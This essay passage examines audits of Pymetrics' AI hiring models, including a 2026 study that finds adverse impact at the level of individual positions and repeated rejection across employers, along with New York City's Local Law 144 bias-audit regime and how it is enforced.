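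Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, design, scope and communication can matter much more to its impact than whether the auditor is internal or external. Internal auditors may fail to persuade managers, and companies can ignore external ones. Audits with specific findings and demands tend to achieve more. Critics said ORCAA's report on HireVue was too general to support any particular demand. Birhane and colleagues note that HireVue announced changes such as halting facial analysis only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

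The Pymetrics audit was specific enough that the auditors could have made a clear demand if the models had failed. But the contract allowed Pymetrics to fix problems without requiring it to, and the auditors could have put pressure on the company only by publishing.

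## What later studies of hiring tools found

The Northeastern auditors tested Pymetrics' models on past players and relied on the company's account of what happened to real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real applicants, using records Pymetrics gave them of about 4.2 million applications. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records included each applicant's score, Pymetrics' recommendation and, if the applicant had reported it, race.

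### Pass rates for real applicants

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled figures satisfy the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' own researchers had reported a similar result in 2023.

But no employer hires for all 1,746 positions, and the Uniform Guidelines apply the rule job by job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated the impact ratio for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

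Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 showed adverse impact. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. After the correction, 82 positions (10.62%) still showed adverse impact. Many were popular, and together they received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact after the correction, and these received 14.74% of that group's applications. Very few positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic or White applicants.

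The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of Black applicants' applications. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

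An invented example shows how pooling can hide such gaps:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position one | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Position two | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both positions | 110 of 200 | 97 of 200 | 0.88 |

The gap at position one is statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests, with a test statistic of about 2.5 against the researchers' threshold of 1.96. Position two slightly favors Black applicants, so pooling the positions raises the ratio to 0.88 and hides the problem. Black applicants to position one still face it, because a different employer's higher pass rate doesn't help them.

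Pooling positions by type of work also hid most of the gaps. Among computing and mathematical jobs, 16.7% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but the ratio for the whole category was 0.809, just above the threshold.

The study also covered combinations of race and gender, which the 2020 audit had left out. Of all applications from Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The figure for Black men was 35.43%. These shares are higher than the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole partly because each group is compared with the most selected group, whose pass rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

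### What this means for the 2020 audit

Wilson's team found that the software tested each model on the bias group. A model can pass that test and still fail with the people who apply for a particular job, so these later results don't show that the team misread the code. The auditors themselves had raised the possibility of such failures when they questioned whether the bias group resembled real applicants.

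The two projects also covered different models and cutoffs. The audit described Pymetrics' standard process in summer 2020, while the study includes models from before and after that date and perhaps some of the customized models that the auditors excluded. The study used a single cutoff, a score of 0.5, which passed 58.2% of applicants at the average position. Pymetrics' promise in 2020 concerned cutoffs at the 50th and 70th percentiles. Bommasani and colleagues cite the audit as support for Pymetrics' claim that it tries to remove bias from its models, and they don't accuse the auditors of a mistake. They note that audits of this kind can't observe outcomes once a model is in use.

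The results do weaken one argument in the audit. Wilson and colleagues had played down their doubts about the bias group because Pymetrics said it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. If Pymetrics did this, the retests probably missed some failures or caught them late. One possible reason is that 555 models served the 1,746 positions, so retesting each model could have pooled several positions and hidden the gaps between them. The study gives four-year totals, so it can't show whether Pymetrics replaced a model after finding a problem.

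The study's largest gap is that about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they had to leave out many applicants and all the positions where too few applicants reported their race. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the ratios themselves could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race did better or worse than those who didn't.

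The researchers also did not find that any employer broke the law. An employer can still defend such a test as valid, and the researchers had no information on how well applicants would have done the job. They also could not tell whether Pymetrics could have built a fairer model that served the employer equally well, or how recruiters used the recommendations. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate impact protections that make employers answer that question. Neither the 2020 audit nor the 2026 study established whether Pymetrics measures what the job requires.

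### Rejection by every employer

The researchers were mainly interested in whether different employers reject the same people, which the four-fifths rule doesn't measure. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, about 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If both employers use the same model, 40% will. Pymetrics usually built separate models, but it stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so similar models could keep rejecting the same person.

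Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. But the researchers found this excess at every number of applications they examined, and the result for four positions covers more than 35,000 people.

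For comparison, they reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment used only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks, which were less than half as common as Pymetrics recommendations.

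The researchers also had Pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 applicants. All 939 passed at least 52 models, but an applicant would have needed to apply to about 25 positions to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent of one another.

Repeated rejection may be correct, since a valid test would also keep rejecting people who were unsuited to the jobs they chose. Without data on job performance, the researchers can't tell whether the rejections were mistakes. Still, an auditor who examines only one client's model, as the Northeastern team mostly did, can't detect repeated rejection.

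### How the researchers got the data

The data agreement for the study closely resembles the 2020 contract. It has the same 30-day review, possible patent delay, provision for describing repairs and 24-hour deadline for deleting the data. Pymetrics could again remove confidential information but could not veto or rewrite the findings.

The differences lie mostly outside the publication terms:

- The agreement provides for data but no payment.
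- It describes a research program on whether Pymetrics' models favor and reject the same people everywhere, along with various comparisons between groups. It does not ask the researchers to check a promise the company had made.
- No Pymetrics employee co-wrote the paper, though the researchers thank Frida Polli and others for helping them understand the data.
- Neither side could use the other's name in publicity without written consent. The 2020 contract had allowed Pymetrics to name the university in a press release.

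Bommasani and colleagues say these conditions follow the recommendations of Young and colleagues, who had criticized the 2020 audit. The researchers still depended on Pymetrics, which recommended the 0.5 cutoff, discussed the data cleaning with them and ran the simulation. Either side could also end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers would then have had to stop using the data, but they would have kept their right to publish. A company could use that clause to stop a study that was going badly for it. Pymetrics didn't, and since the results were unfavorable to it, there is little reason to suspect that it selected the data to look good.

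Both teams were free to publish unfavorable findings, so the publication terms probably don't explain why the later results were so much worse for Pymetrics. More likely, the results differed because the teams studied different things. Wilson's team read the code and trained alternative models, but saw no recommendations for real applicants. The later team had the recommendations but couldn't see how Pymetrics had developed the models. A team with both kinds of access could have investigated why the 82 positions failed and whether a better model was available.

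The paper thanks Christo Wilson and Deb Raji for feedback. It warns that its results may discourage companies from sharing data, or even from collecting applicants' race and gender. Pymetrics shared more than most companies do, and the resulting paper was damaging to it. The paper therefore suggests that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Such a law would also cover companies that never volunteer access.

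### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits rather than research access. Employers may not use certain automated tools to assess candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The city's official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), defines an independent auditor as someone who exercises "objective and impartial judgment". It rules out anyone who:

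- works for the employer or for the vendor of the tool
- has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, wherever they work now
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or the vendor

This excludes employees and investors, but the vendor may still arrange the audit. The city does not approve auditors, and the guidance does not stop a vendor from choosing and paying one. So the law requires independence but does not adopt the main changes Raji and colleagues had proposed to secure it.

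The law also requires little of auditors, who must only calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. No particular result counts as a failure, and the law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "disparate impact audit" to the law's "bias audit" because the auditors measure only one kind of bias in a few groups.

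The guidance also lets an auditor pool data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position, so an audit could follow the guidance and still miss all 82 positions they found.

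### The published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

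The low number doesn't prove that employers broke the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or believes it doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But the reported ratios are often unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much the missing data could change the ratios, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest values possible.

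Suppose an audit lists 100 Black applicants, 50 of whom passed, and the group with the highest pass rate passed at 60%. The impact ratio is 0.83. Suppose there are also 50 applicants of unknown race. If all 50 were Black and none passed, the pass rate for Black applicants would fall to 50 of 150, and the ratio to 0.56. If all 50 were Black and all passed, the ratio would be 1.11.

In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 often can't rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, though neither is an estimate of how many tools violate it.

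Some audits had little connection to real hiring. Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats people. For tools that produce scores, the law requires auditors to compare how often each group scores above the median, although employers set their own cutoffs. Gerchick and colleagues also mention an auditor that declares whether tools have "passed", and they found no published audit in which it had failed one.

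### The BABL AI audits of Pymetrics

Harver, another hiring-software company, bought Pymetrics in August 2022. BABL AI audited the Pymetrics product under this system in 2023 and again in 2025. In its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), BABL AI states that its fee had no bearing on its decision and that its lead auditors hold certificates from ForHumanity, whose director had dismissed company-commissioned reports as consulting. The firm also used published criteria, and on paper its audit was more formal than Wilson's.

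BABL AI's audit was shallower than the Northeastern team's. Pymetrics calculated the selection rates itself, and BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched parts of the analysis. The Northeastern team had run the code with its own data and tried to defeat the bias test.

The 2023 audit used applications from 2022, the last year of the Stanford-led study. It pooled all jobs with demographic data at employers with a presence in New York City and didn't examine positions individually. The product passed every part of the audit. Its impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.915, close to the 0.90 implied by the study's pooled selection rates.

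The published tables also appear to contain errors. The men in the table of combined groups add up to 237,416, but the table by gender lists only 197,821 men, probably because someone swapped the labels for men and women. The selection rates by race seem too low because the totals include applicants of unknown gender, almost none of whom appear among those selected. Neither mistake brings a ratio below 0.8, so BABL AI might not consider them material, but a simple recalculation would have caught both.

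The 2025 audit covered applications from 2024, and Harver again did the testing. Every reported ratio was above 0.9, and Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any racial group large enough for the auditors to calculate a ratio. This may reflect real improvement or a different mix of jobs and applicants, and it's impossible to tell which from pooled figures. The calculations by race left out 317,513 applicants whose race was unknown, about two-thirds of the total. The audit also tested only the 50th percentile, although the product still had a "Highly Recommend" tier above it.

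In its cover note, *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics tells readers that the audit's findings ensure its tools are "fair and unbiased". But BABL AI had written in the attached report that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". Polli had overstated the 2020 audit in much the same way, so requiring an independent auditor did not solve that problem.

### Enforcement

When Gerchick and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. In a report that December, the New York State Comptroller called the city's efforts "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to a vendor's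 blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years.

A shortage of complaints is not reassuring, because applicants can't complain about a missing audit for a tool they don't know about. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, the city had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their tools or post audits, and applicants often didn't know that software was screening them.

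Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency responsible for enforcement has since gained more money, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A stronger agency could catch more employers that skip the audit, but Local Law 144 would still allow an employer to publish a bad result and keep using the tool.
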